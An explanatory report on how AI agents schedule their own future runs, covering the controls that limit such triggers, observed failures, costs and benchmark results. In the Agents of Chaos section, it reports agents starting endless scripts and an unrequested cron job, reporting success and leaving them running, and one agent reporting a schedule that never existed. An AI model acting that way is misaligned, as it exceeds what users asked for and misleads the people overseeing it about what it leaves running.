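# Approval gates, expiry dates and quotas for triggers that AI agents create

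## What is a trigger that an AI agent creates?

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act as well as write. The model outputs a structured request, known as a tool call, to do something such as read a file, run a command or send an email. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. The agent starts running when a person sends a message, and once the run ends it does nothing until someone sends another.

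Many agents can now arrange their own next run. An agent-created trigger is an instruction that an AI agent stores through a tool to start a later run at a set time, at intervals or when an event occurs. The scheduler is the program that stores these triggers and starts a run when one is due. A run that starts this way, without a message from a person, is a scheduled run.

Since the 1970s, Unix computers have used a scheduler called cron to run jobs such as backups and clean-up scripts at fixed times, from a list that people write. Triggers that agents create differ in two ways. First, the agent can write to the list itself. *Springdrift* (2026), which describes a runtime for long-lived agents, gives this as the difference between its scheduler and standard cron. Second, the entry usually holds a prompt in ordinary language, which a model interprets when the trigger fires, instead of a fixed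 command. Some products are more restrictive. In the agent-building toolkit documented in Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks*, a trigger has to name a method in the developer's own code, so a programmer has already decided which code will run.

Many agents run on a timer they did not set. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) describes Hive, a system for running coding agents that supports two arrangements. In one, the agent registers its own cron job and runs on a fixed schedule. In the other, a supervisor program decides when to start each agent and sends it work. Only the first uses a trigger that the agent created. Hive's production deployment uses the supervisor for every agent, after agents that kept their own loops had silently stopped.

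### From a sentence to a stored job

Suppose a programmer using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, types "check every hour whether the build has finished". (A build is the automated process that compiles and often tests a piece of software.) Claude Code gives the model three tools for this, which Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* lists as `CronCreate`, `CronList` and `CronDelete`. The model calls `CronCreate`, which takes four arguments: a cron expression, the prompt to run, whether the job recurs, and whether to try to save the job to disk.

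A cron expression has five fields: minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week. An asterisk in a field means "every". The build check needs `0 * * * *`, which matches minute 0 of every hour of every day.

Claude Code then stores the job under an eight-character ID and reports the schedule back to the user. What a stored job looks like is easiest to see in Hermes Agent, an agent from the company Nous Research, because Nous Research's *Cron Internals* prints a full record. Filled in for the build check, and without the fields that don't matter here, it would read:

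```
{
  "id": "5c07e1b94a2d",
  "name": "Build check",
  "prompt": "Check whether the build of the release branch has finished. Report the result.",
  "schedule": { "kind": "cron", "expr": "0 * * * *" },
  "repeat": { "times": null, "completed": 0 },
  "state": "scheduled",
  "created_at": "2026-10-07T14:20:00Z",
  "next_run_at": "2026-10-07T15:00:00Z"
}
```

This is a pending job, meaning the scheduler has stored it and it has not yet finished, expired or been deleted. The prompt is more specific than the user's sentence because Hermes runs every scheduled job in a fresh session with no conversation history. If the stored text said only "the build", the model would not know at 15:00 which build was meant. Claude Code's session jobs run inside the session that created them, where the earlier conversation is still available.

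Every 60 seconds the Hermes scheduler reads its job file and picks out the jobs in the "scheduled" state whose next run time has passed. For each one it starts a session, runs the prompt, delivers the answer and computes the next run time. Claude Code's scheduler looks for due jobs every second, but it waits for the agent to finish any reply in progress. According to Anthropic, it also shifts start times so that sessions don't all call the company's servers at the same moment, and an hourly job can start up to half an hour late, by the same number of minutes each time.

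The job should stop when the build ends, but no field in the record stores that condition. It appears only in the prompt, if anywhere. If the build finishes at 15:40, the 16:00 run reports that it has finished, and the 17:00 and 18:00 runs report it again unless someone or something deletes the job.

### Four kinds of trigger

A one-shot job fires once. A request such as "In 45 minutes, check whether the build has finished" creates one, and in Claude Code the job deletes itself after running. If the build takes 50 minutes, the check runs too early, and the user hears nothing more unless the agent schedules another.

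A recurring job, like the hourly check, fires until something ends it. That may be a deletion, an expiry rule or, in Hermes, a repeat count that the creator set in advance. The `null` in the record above means that there is no repeat count.

In a self-paced loop, the agent ends each run by choosing the delay before the next one. Claude Code has a separate tool for this, `ScheduleWakeup`, which takes a delay, a reason and a prompt. The delay must be between one minute and one hour, and Anthropic describes short waits while a build is finishing and longer ones when nothing is pending. The agent ends the loop by calling the same tool with a stop flag. If the agent neither schedules another run nor stops the loop, Claude Code schedules one fallback run about 20 minutes later and ends the loop if that run doesn't reschedule either. Unlike a recurring job, a self-paced loop therefore stops by default.

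An event trigger starts a run when a message arrives from another system rather than at a set time, so the build server could start the agent when the build finishes. Claude Code's `RemoteTrigger` tool can attach an event source, such as activity on the code-hosting site GitHub, to an existing task, and Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)* describes jobs that fire when an outside service calls a web address. An event trigger is the best fit for the build check because the agent runs once, when the build finishes, and doesn't have to keep checking. The drawback is that outside events determine how often the agent runs. Anthropic starts a separate session for each matching GitHub event, so two updates to the same proposed code change cause two runs.

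These kinds of trigger can do many of the same things. *ReLiveGym* (2026) is a test environment that replays weeks of real events to long-running agents. It compares agents that manage their own one-time and recurring jobs, agents that sleep for a chosen time, and agents that rely on a watcher to wake them. It notes that all three mechanisms let the agent wake whenever it chooses.

### Jobs that end with the session and jobs that outlive it

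Where the scheduler keeps a trigger matters as much as what kind of trigger it is. Claude Code's ordinary jobs belong to a session and fire only while the program is running and idle. Closing the terminal stops them. Resuming the session restores unexpired jobs made with `CronCreate`, but the user has to restart a self-paced loop. This is a crude but fairly effective safeguard against forgotten jobs, because they tend to stop when the person leaves. However, a user can also move a session into the background, where its loops keep running without a terminal.

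Durable jobs outlast the session that created them. A Claude Code job's fourth argument can request that the job be saved to disk, but not every session supports this. Where it isn't supported, Claude Code accepts the request and creates a session-only job anyway. The desktop version keeps tasks on the user's machine and starts a fresh session for each run, but only while the app is open and the computer is awake. If the computer sleeps through several scheduled times, the app starts one catch-up run for the latest of them, so a task meant for 9 in the morning may run at 11 at night. Cloud tasks run on Anthropic's servers, even with the user's laptop closed. They run under the user's own account, and their commits and messages carry the user's name.

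An agent can also create cloud triggers, because it can call `RemoteTrigger` like any other tool. A request typed into a terminal session can therefore create a job that runs without the terminal.

### The life of a trigger, and where each control acts

A trigger passes through up to five stages: requested, created, firing, renewed and ended. The request does not have to come from a person. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions that examined the source code of several agents, found that the built-in instructions of one, Letta Code, require a future invocation for any commitment that extends beyond the current turn. An agent that follows them will set a trigger when it promises to do something later, even if the user did not ask for a reminder.

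The controls act at different points in that life:

| Control | When it acts | Effect on the hourly build check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval gate | After the request, before the first firing | No run happens until a person confirms the job |
| Quota on pending jobs | At creation | The scheduler refuses the job if the list is full |
| Quota on runs or tokens | At each firing | The scheduler skips the 16:00 run if the budget is spent |
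| Expiry | While the job is pending | The job ends after a set time, number of firings or period of disuse, unless somebody renews it |
| Chain-depth limit | At creation, if a scheduled run is the creator | A check may set a follow-up only if the chain is still short enough |
| Self-scheduling ban | At the start of each scheduled run | The 15:00 run has no scheduling tool at all |

With an approval gate, the scheduler can either wait for a person to agree before it stores a job, or store the job in a dormant state. Hermes optionally supports the second approach. A job created as paused has no next run time until somebody resumes it.

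The other controls differ in how abruptly they act. *Springdrift* applies its run and token quotas when a job fires, so a job over the limit stays on the list but misses its runs until the next hour. Claude Code lets an expiring job fire one last time and then deletes it. Renewing the job means cancelling it and creating it again, which puts it back through whatever checks apply at creation.

Chain depth is the number of scheduling steps between a run and the last human request behind it. The programmer's message starts a run at depth 0, that run creates the hourly job, and every firing of the job has depth 1. In a self-paced loop, each run sets the trigger for the next, so the hundredth wake-up has depth 100. A depth limit of five would therefore stop the loop after its fifth wake-up but not affect the hourly job, even if both did the same work equally often.

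The self-scheduling ban is blunter because it doesn't count anything. By default, Hermes disables its scheduling tool inside scheduled runs. That tool also deletes jobs, so unless the user has turned off the ban, the 16:00 run that finds the build finished cannot delete the job that started the run.

### Why a trigger is not an ordinary tool call

When an agent runs a command, the result comes back immediately, so the agent or a person following along can react to a mistake. A call to `CronCreate` returns little more than confirmation that the job exists, and the job's effects come later and repeatedly. One decision to create an hourly job that lasts the seven days Claude Code allows leads to 24 × 7 = 168 runs, and each run can make many tool calls.

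Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists shell commands and file edits as needing the user's permission in Claude Code's manual mode, but not `CronCreate`, `ScheduleWakeup` or `RemoteTrigger`. Storing a prompt changes nothing in the user's files, and the permission rules still apply to whatever the later run tries to do. Letting an agent create a trigger without permission therefore makes sense if someone is there to answer permission requests during that run.

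Often nobody is present to approve what a triggered run does. A desktop run that reaches a permission prompt stalls until the user finds its session and responds. A cloud run normally starts in a mode where a second model, acting as a classifier, allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for a person. The run stops to ask only in certain cases, such as after repeated blocks. Anthropic also specifies that the stored prompt of a cloud task is "not live user input" and cannot count as approval for anything the run does.

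*Agentao* (2026) describes a runtime for embedding agents in other software, with unattended use planned from the start. In one case, an outside scheduler launches a nightly digest when no person is available to answer questions. The host software fixes the number of steps, the tools, the working directory and the exact form of the output beforehand. If the agent hits a denied operation, runs out of steps or leaves out the required closing line, the run fails with a visible error.

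## What goes wrong when agents leave triggers running?

The controls exist to prevent six kinds of failure. Each control can also cause a seventh, in which a needed run never happens.

| Failure | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unwanted trigger | Nobody meant to ask for it | A user asks once whether the build has finished, and the agent also stores an hourly check |
| Forgotten trigger | Nobody remembers it | A programmer starts a half-hourly check before bed and doesn't think of it again for a day |
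| Stale trigger | The reason for it has passed | The build finished at 15:40, and the hourly check is still reporting it at midnight |
| Planted trigger | An outsider induced the agent to create it | A stranger's email leads the agent to store a daily job |
| Overload | Runs are too many or too frequent | A check that could run hourly runs every minute, 1,440 times a day |
| Multiplication | Triggers create further triggers | Each run of a check stores another check |
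| Missed run | A needed run silently never happens | The laptop is asleep when a reminder to renew a certificate falls due |

One trigger can fit several rows, but a forgotten trigger isn't always stale, or a stale one forgotten. A nightly backup check may stay useful long after everybody has forgotten it, and a user may see a stale trigger's messages every hour and never get round to deleting it. An unwanted or planted trigger is wrong from the moment the agent creates it, so a person could in principle refuse it then. A forgotten or stale trigger usually looks fine when it is created and goes wrong later.

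### Four attempts to start a loop

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed observation of agents leaving work running. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with a handful of agents and tried to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own machines. Each had an owner, a virtual machine, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. They could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights.

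An OpenClaw agent can act without a new message from a person through cron jobs, which work much as they do in Claude Code or Hermes, or through the heartbeat. For the heartbeat, OpenClaw starts a run every 30 minutes by default and prompts the agent to follow a checklist in a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`. If nothing needs attention, the agent answers `HEARTBEAT_OK`, which OpenClaw hides from the user. The agent can edit the checklist, so it can give itself future work without creating a job.

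Case Study 4 began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and the owner shut one down. A person turned out to have been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried four times to produce a real loop, all through Discord.

In the first attempt, someone other than the owner asked an agent named Ash to look for recently modified files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one such file, checked it at increasing intervals for about three minutes, and stopped.

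For the second attempt, the researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into `HEARTBEAT.md` and watch that file for staleness, so that each check would change the file it was watching. Ash started two background shell scripts that looped endlessly, one to monitor the file and one to update it, and replied "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly identified the problems, including wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later. It still left both scripts running and offered to build a more scalable version.

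In the third attempt, Ash contacted a second agent, Flux, to compare notes on their projects. Flux began to treat its own earlier messages as coming from another copy of itself and posted its source code in the channel for comparison. It ended the exchange after about six minutes.

The researcher started the long loop on the fourth attempt by telling Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a comment and a follow-up question. The agents did so for at least nine days and used roughly 60,000 tokens, the word fragments companies use to measure and bill for the text a model processes. They also designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux created a cron job with no end date to check for new messages from Ash.

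The nine days are less surprising than they sound, because the agents were following an instruction with no end. The scripts and the cron job are stronger evidence, because nobody had asked for a permanent process, yet Ash and Flux each set one up, reported success and moved on. Flux's job fits two rows of the table because its owner never wanted it and an outsider's request led to it. Limits in the scheduler could have applied to that job, but not to Ash's shell scripts, which ran outside the scheduler.

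Shapira and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the lack of a "self-model", meaning that the agents did not recognise when an action exceeded their competence or what they had left behind. Ash's answer about the ten files complicates that explanation a little, because the model could describe the consequences quite well when a person asked about them. Nothing had prompted it to do so before it started the scripts.

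#### The evidence on the other side

The same study gives good reason to doubt that agents often schedule their own work. Shapira and colleagues had expected agents with a goal, such as setting up an email account, to write the remaining steps into the heartbeat checklist or a cron job and keep working. The agents very rarely or never did this. They asked their owners for detailed instructions instead, even Ash, whose owner had told it to act autonomously.

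Technical faults may account for part of this. Heartbeats and cron jobs were buggy during the study. Scheduled tasks often failed to fire, and some agents had no working cron function for the first few days. The team upgraded OpenClaw mid-study, on 10 February, which fixed part of the problem. Even after that, the researchers did not see agents organise their own work this way without explicit instructions.

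Every leftover process in Case Study 4 followed a person's request, which the agent chose to fulfil in a permanent way. This suggests that the more likely problem in early 2026 was agents creating endless jobs for temporary requests, rather than inventing projects for themselves.

"Two attempts out of four" is not a failure rate, because the participants were trying to cause trouble and escalated their requests from one attempt to the next. Shapira and colleagues say that they aimed to show that failures exist, not to estimate how often they occur. The four attempts also involved only two of the study's agents, Ash and Flux, which both ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 took no part. Results from two agents on one early-2026 model may not carry over to later models, which could do better or worse.

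### Leftover schedules outside the laboratory

Most public accounts of runaway schedules come from the people who paid for them, and most involve a trigger that a person set or that came with the product. So they are better evidence of what a leftover trigger can cost than of how often agents leave one behind.

The clearest case of a forgotten trigger comes from a Reddit post by a user called procrastinator_eng, who started a recurring prompt with Claude Code's `/loop` command and forgot about it. The prompt ran 46 times in 26 hours on Claude Opus 4.7. Together with a long analytics session that the user had also left open, it cost about $6,000. *One Unattended Claude Loop Cost a Developer $6,000 Overnight*, a second-hand account, dates the episode to late April and says the prompt checked open pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting review) every half hour. The user checked the spending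 dashboard, but it showed only a fraction of the cost because its figures lagged by several days. The first warning was an email about the account's limit.

According to procrastinator_eng, the loop was expensive because each call sent the entire conversation, which grew from a few hundred tokens to 800,000 by the 46th turn. Jobs that run inside an existing session do resend their history this way, but Hermes avoids this by starting every job in a new session. It is less clear whether this explains the $6,000 cost, though the price in another user's story allows a rough calculation.

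Notebookcheck's *Free to use AI tool can burn through hundreds of Dollars* (February 2026) relays a post on X about OpenClaw's heartbeat. Each check sent about 120,000 tokens of context to a Claude Opus model and cost about $0.75. Some 25 checks overnight cost $18.75 and only confirmed that nothing was due yet. The article's projection of around $250 a week holds if the checks continue day and night, since 48 checks a day for 7 days at $0.75 each come to $252.

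These figures work out to $6.25 per million tokens. If Opus 4.7 cost about the same, $6,000 would buy 960 million tokens, or 1,200 calls at the full 800,000 tokens. That is about 26 full-length calls for each of the 46 runs. The loop could have made that many calls if it used many tools in each run, but the forgotten analytics session may well have caused much of the bill. The user's account does not separate the loop's cost from the session's.

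The nine-day exchange used 60,000 tokens, half of what one heartbeat check sent in the Notebookcheck story. The totals may not be comparable, since Shapira and colleagues do not say whether theirs includes conversation history sent again with each message. Still, how long a trigger runs is a poor guide to its cost. An hourly job with a short prompt can cost less over several weeks than a bloated session costs overnight.

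Repeated failures can be an early sign of overload. The developer Pouria Mojabi describes a misconfigured cron job that used up his token budget while he was at dinner. The "journal cron", as he calls it, had failed four times in a row beforehand, and he thinks this should have warned him. He is the only source for the incident.

Sometimes the trigger is fine and the scheduler is at fault. On the forum of Cursor, an AI code editor, the thread *Scheduled automation ran twice* describes jobs that each ran an hour early and again at the correct local time. Cursor's staff confirmed the duplication. In another thread, *AI agent triggered itself when I was at lunch*, an agent resumed its session after the computer slept or woke, although a question to the user was still unanswered. Staff treated this as a bug. Closer scrutiny of what agents schedule would not have prevented either incident, because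 neither involved an unwanted trigger.

Stopping a job can also fail. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents in isolated containers and tested Claude Code's tool for stopping a background task. In all five runs, the tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. A user who checked the list would conclude that the work had ended. Li and colleagues calculate that, with so few runs, the true failure rate could be as low as 57 percent. The test covered background processes, not cron jobs.

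Multiplication has the least public evidence. Nous Research gives "runaway scheduling loops" as the reason for Hermes's self-scheduling ban, but its warning cites no incident. The closest of the cases above is Flux's polling job, a single job that created no others.

### When the needed run never happens

A missed run is easy to overlook because it produces no bill and no message. A user who hears nothing from an hourly server check can't tell whether the server is healthy or the check has stopped running.

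An agent that puts a schedule in the wrong place can leave runs that cost money without doing the scheduled work. ClawdBytes' *I let Claude autonomously deploy OpenClaw and write an honest review* (2026) summarises a ten-hour test in which Claude installed and configured OpenClaw by itself. Claude wrote a schedule into `HEARTBEAT.md` as if the platform would treat the file as a cron definition. OpenClaw only passes the file to the model as text, so a smaller model, Mistral Small 3.2, had to compare "08:30 CET" with the current time at every heartbeat. It repeatedly answered `HEARTBEAT_OK`. The runs took place on time, but the software hid their answers and the scheduled work did not happen. One test in a second-hand digest can't show how common the mistake is, but it shows how an agent can believably report that it has scheduled something when no trigger exists.

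Clock changes can also cause failures. On 8 March 2026 the desktop version of Claude froze for users with scheduled tasks in time zones that had moved to summer time overnight. Anthropic's *Claude Desktop app unresponsive* (2026) traces the fault to tasks scheduled for the skipped hour, which sent the app into an infinite loop searching for a time that did not exist. The freeze also interrupted whatever else those users were doing in the app.

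Li and colleagues resumed a Claude Code session and found that its scheduled task was still there but did not fire in headless mode, where the program runs a task from the command line without its interactive interface. Session jobs wait for the program to be idle, and a headless run may never be idle long enough. A script that resumes a session this way would find the job listed and wait for it, but the job would not run.

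Hermes's documentation describes several ways that scheduled jobs can fail. Two copies of its background service on one machine can compete for the same lock, and Nous Research warns that jobs may then run late or not at all. A job can also run normally and deliver nothing, either because the destination is wrong or because the agent's answer contained a marker that means "stay silent". To guard against such failures, Hermes's status command labels a job overdue if its next run time is more than 15 minutes in the past. The scheduler also checks before each run that credentials and delivery targets work, and if they don't, it sends one alert and doesn't call the model.

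It is harder to decide what to do about a run that is already late. Nous Research lets a cron job catch up only within half its period, with a minimum of two minutes and a maximum of two hours. If a server is down from 08:50 until 11:30, a daily job set for 09:00 is already two and a half hours late when the server returns. That is past the two-hour maximum, so the job waits until the next morning. The owner can widen the window to 24 hours. Claude Code's desktop version, by contrast, may run a morning task late at night. A longer window reduces missed runs but allows more stale ones, so the right length depends on the task. A backup is still useful if it runs late, but a summary of the morning's meetings is of little use at 23:00.

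According to OpenClaw's documentation, its history now lists separately whether a job ran, whether its result reached the user and whether the whole request was completed. OpenClaw can also recover work missed during a restart or clock change without reviving finished jobs. This history would make the heartbeat failure in the ClawdBytes test easier to diagnose only if Claude had created a real job, since it can't list a schedule that exists only as text in a file.

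### How often each failure happens

No published study measures how often any of the seven failures happens. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) has the largest collection of complaints about OpenClaw. The researchers searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026, found 162 about concrete security concerns, and added 180 security reports from the project's own issue tracker. The reports describe weaknesses such as poor access control and exposed data, but the researchers don't claim to have confirmed each one. The 162 posts are a share of Reddit discussion, so dividing them by 25,000 doesn't measure how many installations or scheduled jobs went wrong.

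The anecdotes are also skewed towards expensive failures, because people post on Reddit about a forgotten job that costs $6,000 but not about one that costs five cents a day. Missed runs are probably the most underreported, because people have to notice that something didn't happen before they can complain about it. The closest thing to a frequency is the remark by Shapira and colleagues that scheduled tasks "frequently failed to fire", which describes one buggy version of one product.

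Planted triggers are a special case because an attacker chooses when to try. How often they occur depends on how many people try to plant them and how easily the agent complies. In Case Study 4, researchers were deliberately trying.

Calculating how often triggers keep firing after nobody wants them would require knowing how many triggers agents create and whether anybody still wanted each one when it last fired. A scheduler can count the triggers. Anthropic could do this for the cloud tasks on its own servers, but Hermes keeps its jobs in a file on the user's machine, where no one else sees them. Finding out whether a trigger was still wanted requires asking the users.

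## What would be lost if agents could not set their own triggers?

If agents had no scheduling tool, users could still schedule runs themselves, though less conveniently. A programmer who wants an hourly build check could add it to cron. But an agent could no longer pick a time based on something it learns later, when the user isn't there to change the schedule. Several benchmarks from 2026 give a rough idea of how useful that ability is, though none compared agents with and without an approval gate, an expiry rule or a quota.

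### What agents use triggers for

*Springdrift* has four types of job: reminders, to-dos, appointments and recurring tasks. Reminders and appointments usually come with a time. If a user types "remind me at four to renew the certificate", the agent only turns that sentence into a job, and the user could have set the same reminder in a calendar app.

Follow-ups are different because the user may not know to ask for them. Suppose an agent emails a supplier on Monday and needs an answer by Thursday. It should check for a reply on Wednesday, even though nobody asked it to. The *Springdrift* agent can create follow-ups of this kind and schedule sessions for its own work.

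Some agents can also adjust how often they run. In *CORAL* (2026), several agents work on open-ended problems, and a manager program interrupts each agent after every evaluation of its work to prompt it to reflect. An agent can change this to every third evaluation if the interruptions come too often.

Many agents that contact people unprompted don't set their own triggers. *A Life of Its Own* describes the usual arrangement in open-source assistants and companions, in which code sets the timer and the model decides what to do when the timer goes off. A ban on agent-created triggers would leave those products mostly as they are.

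### Three ways of waking, over simulated weeks

*ReLiveGym*, by Xisen Jin and colleagues, tests timing over weeks. It replays news, prediction-market prices, company filings and Reddit posts from March 2026 onwards on a simulated clock, so an agent sees only what had appeared by that moment. The clock moves only when the agent waits. Jin and colleagues gave eight language models eight tasks, which lasted between two weeks and two months, and three ways to wait:

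- With the sleep tool, the agent names a duration and continues when the time is up.
- With a watcher, the agent writes a short Python program that looks for something, such as a new headline about interest rates, and hands control back to the model when it finds it. The model uses no tokens while the program waits.
- With managed jobs, the agent can create, change and delete its own one-shot and recurring jobs. It also wakes on a baseline schedule that the researchers set, such as every six hours for the news task, and it cannot change that schedule.

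They ran each combination three to six times. The table shows the average of the published scores for all eight models. A perfect score is 100 on every task. In forecasting, an agent that always gave the base rate would score zero, so a negative score is worse than always giving the base rate.

| Task | What the agent must do | Sleep | Watcher | Managed jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web filing | Record company filings before the next stock-market opening | 28 | 50 | 55 |
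| Web broker work | Place protective orders within 2 hours of a trade and answer margin calls within 4 | 54 | 47 | 63 |
| News detection | Send an alert before a prediction market jumps | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Forecasting | Keep probabilities up to date on 60 questions | −7 | −3 | −20 |
| Resolution detection | Notice from the news that a question is settled | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Popularity prediction | Recommend Reddit posts that will draw many comments | 33 | 34 | 27 |
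| Daily digest | Deliver ten popular posts once a day | 92 | 92 | 99 |
| Price check | Report three prices every hour | 68 | 88 | 85 |

Managed jobs had their largest advantage over sleeping on the web filing task. DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 26 with sleeping and 83 with managed jobs, and GPT-5.6 terra scored 23 with sleeping and 83 with managed jobs. Jin and colleagues calculate that the choice of waking mechanism explains 31 percent of the variance in scores among the five strongest models on this task.

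They give the same 31 percent for broker work and again report that managed jobs beat sleeping. Their published averages make this less clear. Four of the eight models scored higher with the sleep tool, including Qwen-3.7-plus, whose 90 was the best broker score under any mechanism. Managed jobs lead overall mainly because three models did very badly or erratically with the sleep tool.

In news detection, an alert counts only if it comes before the price moves. The two GPT-5.6 models scored 10 and 11 with the sleep tool and 17 and 15 with managed jobs. Managed jobs raised the scores, but the models still mostly failed the task.

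The results were reversed in forecasting. Agents with managed jobs woke most often, and each time they tended to move their forecasts closer to a certain yes or no. Agents lost many points for confident wrong answers. GPT-5.6 terra scored 34 with a watcher, 17 with the sleep tool and −5 with managed jobs.

The digest and the price check have their timing built in, and most models handled both well on a regular schedule. Using a watcher could also be much cheaper. On the price check, Qwen-3.7-plus scored 100 for $5.37 a run with a watcher, and 98 for $18.52 with managed jobs. GPT-5.6 terra scored 100 with a watcher, and its runs cost $0.23 each because a program can read and report a price without calling the model.

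Managed jobs usually cost more than sleeping. A news-detection run with GPT-5.6 luna cost $4.84 with the sleep tool, $7.16 with a watcher and $10.81 with managed jobs. Across all configurations, cost and score were only weakly correlated.

Small gaps in the table mean little, because variation between repeated runs of the same model and mechanism was the largest source of variation on every task. Results also depend on the model. On popularity prediction, GPT-5.6 terra scored 65 with a watcher and 19 with managed jobs, while DeepSeek-V4-flash scored 36 with a watcher and 54 with managed jobs. Jin and colleagues left out expensive models such as GPT-5.6 Sol when cheaper ones from the same family already used up $20 in a run. Every run had a hard spending limit, but they did not test how a tighter one would affect the results.

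### How much of the benefit came from a fixed schedule?

The baseline schedule makes the managed-jobs results hard to interpret, because an agent that created no jobs would still wake regularly. In the example run that Jin and colleagues print, GPT-5.6 luna woke every six hours for a week and never added a job. They don't report how many jobs agents created in the other runs.

The good web-filing results may be due to a schedule that a person chose and the agent couldn't drop. If so, they support user-set schedules more than agent-created triggers. The poor forecasting results are also ambiguous, because the agents could not wake less often than the baseline and so may not have chosen the extra wake-ups.

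The same study has a better example of an agent usefully setting its own timing. One task followed a prediction market on whether the US Federal Reserve would go all of 2026 without cutting interest rates. GPT-5.6 terra, using the sleep tool, worked out that the employment figures due on 6 March could move the price. It slept until 13:40, read the news and sent an alert one minute before the price fell. GPT-5.6 luna, on the six-hour baseline, woke at 12:05, sent an alert predicting a rise, and did not wake again until 18:05. A fixed six-hour schedule would not reliably catch a release like this. However, agents rarely planned around releases. Jin and colleagues found such planning in four runs across the sleep and watcher conditions and in none with managed jobs.

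*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) comes closer to comparing timing that an agent chooses with timing that somebody else sets. Eight models went through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step the model had to continue an activity and decide whether any earlier instruction, such as taking medication at 21:00, was due. In one setup the model could turn on a regular reminder to check sources such as email and choose whether it came every 30 or 60 minutes. In two others the software imposed one of those intervals.

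Models that controlled their own reminders got the best overall score, 65.1 percent, compared with 57.8 percent for models reminded every 30 minutes. The score combines correct actions, missed ones and false alarms. The models with half-hourly reminders caught more of the tasks that depended on checking a hidden source, though still only 15.8 percent, and they took many actions that weren't due. In the forecasting result, frequent waking also led agents to do too much.

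The advantage of self-set reminders is smaller when they are compared with a written to-do list. Models that kept a list, with no timer, scored 62.8 percent, so much of the benefit that people might credit to a scheduler could come from writing down what is pending. Liu and Gabriel's reminders also only prompted a model that was already running, whereas a trigger has to start a run that would not otherwise happen.

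### Bad timing that nobody corrects

Agents that choose their own timing can choose badly. In one *ReLiveGym* run of the daily digest task, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked normally for a week, slept for three weeks, and tried to deliver the missing digests on the last day. It averaged 42 on this task with the sleep tool and 96 with managed jobs, where the baseline schedule woke it every day regardless.

In popularity prediction, a Qwen-3.7-plus run made a less obvious mistake by waking only every 12 hours. It scored 5.5, while runs that woke every six hours scored 38. The F1 score combines how many popular posts the agent caught in time with how many of its recommendations were right. A recommendation earns full credit when the post appears and nothing after six hours. An agent that wakes every six hours can reach every post in time for some credit, but one that wakes every 12 hours is too late for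 half of them. This would explain a halving of the credit, but the score fell to a seventh, so the slow run probably had other problems as well.

Once agents had picked an interval, they tended to keep it. On popularity prediction with the sleep tool, the median interval changed by less than an hour from week to week. Jin and colleagues got better results by starting three agents at once, following whichever had done best so far, and dropping the weaker ones early. This raised Qwen's score with the sleep tool from 23.9 to 32.1 and GPT-5.6 luna's from 43.3 to 49.2. It cost 1.61 times as much on average. This method works only where the results of earlier choices become visible within days.

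Short waits cause the opposite problem, because the agent processes its context again each time it wakes. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces the instructions for a tool that lets a coding agent choose when to wake up. Model providers charge less for text they have recently processed and still hold in a cache. For GPT-5.6 luna, *ReLiveGym* lists cached input at a tenth of the normal price. The instructions say that a wait of more than 300 seconds loses this discount. They also advise against waking every 60 seconds during a test run of about eight minutes, since the agent would process its context eight times for one answer. A person who sets a fixed interval faces the same trade-off and has to settle it before knowing how long the tests will take.

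### Waiting for an event instead of a time

An agent waiting for something to happen may not need to choose a time. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) has 100 monitoring tasks on ten imitation websites, such as an email client, a job board and a stock-trading page. In a typical task, the agent has to watch a share price and tell the user when it reaches $520. In 20 of the tasks, the event never happens and the agent has to keep waiting.

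The researchers compared a sleep tool with a tool called `wait_for`, which takes a condition in plain words and a time limit. `wait_for` copies the page's text every second, finds what is new, and has the model check only whether the new text meets the condition. Watching a page that doesn't change uses almost no resources.

| GPT-5.4 result | `wait_for` | Sleep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success, 10-minute tasks | 75% | 68% |
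| Median cost, 10-minute tasks | $0.23 | $1.17 |
| Median reaction time, 10-minute tasks | 52 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Success, tasks stretched to 40 minutes | 69% | 56% |
| Median cost, tasks stretched to 40 minutes | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Median reaction time, tasks stretched to 40 minutes | 55 seconds | 39 seconds |

The sleeping agents were expensive because they slept for only five to ten seconds at a time, or not at all. With the sleep tool, GPT-5.4 also stopped early on several tasks where nothing was supposed to happen, even while its output stated that the event had not occurred. The two older or smaller models, GPT-4o and Qwen 3.5 9B, succeeded about equally often with either tool, but sleeping cost roughly twice as much.

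Sleeping did have one advantage, on tasks where the agent had to act to find out what was new, for example by opening each conversation to look for an attachment. A watcher on a page can't detect information that the page doesn't show. GPT-5.4 succeeded at 60 percent of these tasks with the sleep tool and 50 percent with `wait_for`.

Maldaner and colleagues argue that a fixed schedule turns into slow polling when an event could happen at any moment. They did not test such a schedule, but the delay is easy to calculate. If the event is equally likely at any time, an hourly check finds it half an hour late on average and an hour late at worst. That delay is too long for a ten-minute task but fine for a user who checks a software build twice a day.

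In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed pause after each action of a computer-using agent with a small model that checks whether the screen has settled. On 100 desktop tasks, this cut the time spent on everything except reasoning by 33 percent, and the success rate was 68.0 percent, against 66.3 percent with the fixed pause. These pauses last seconds, so the result is weak evidence about when to wake an agent days later.

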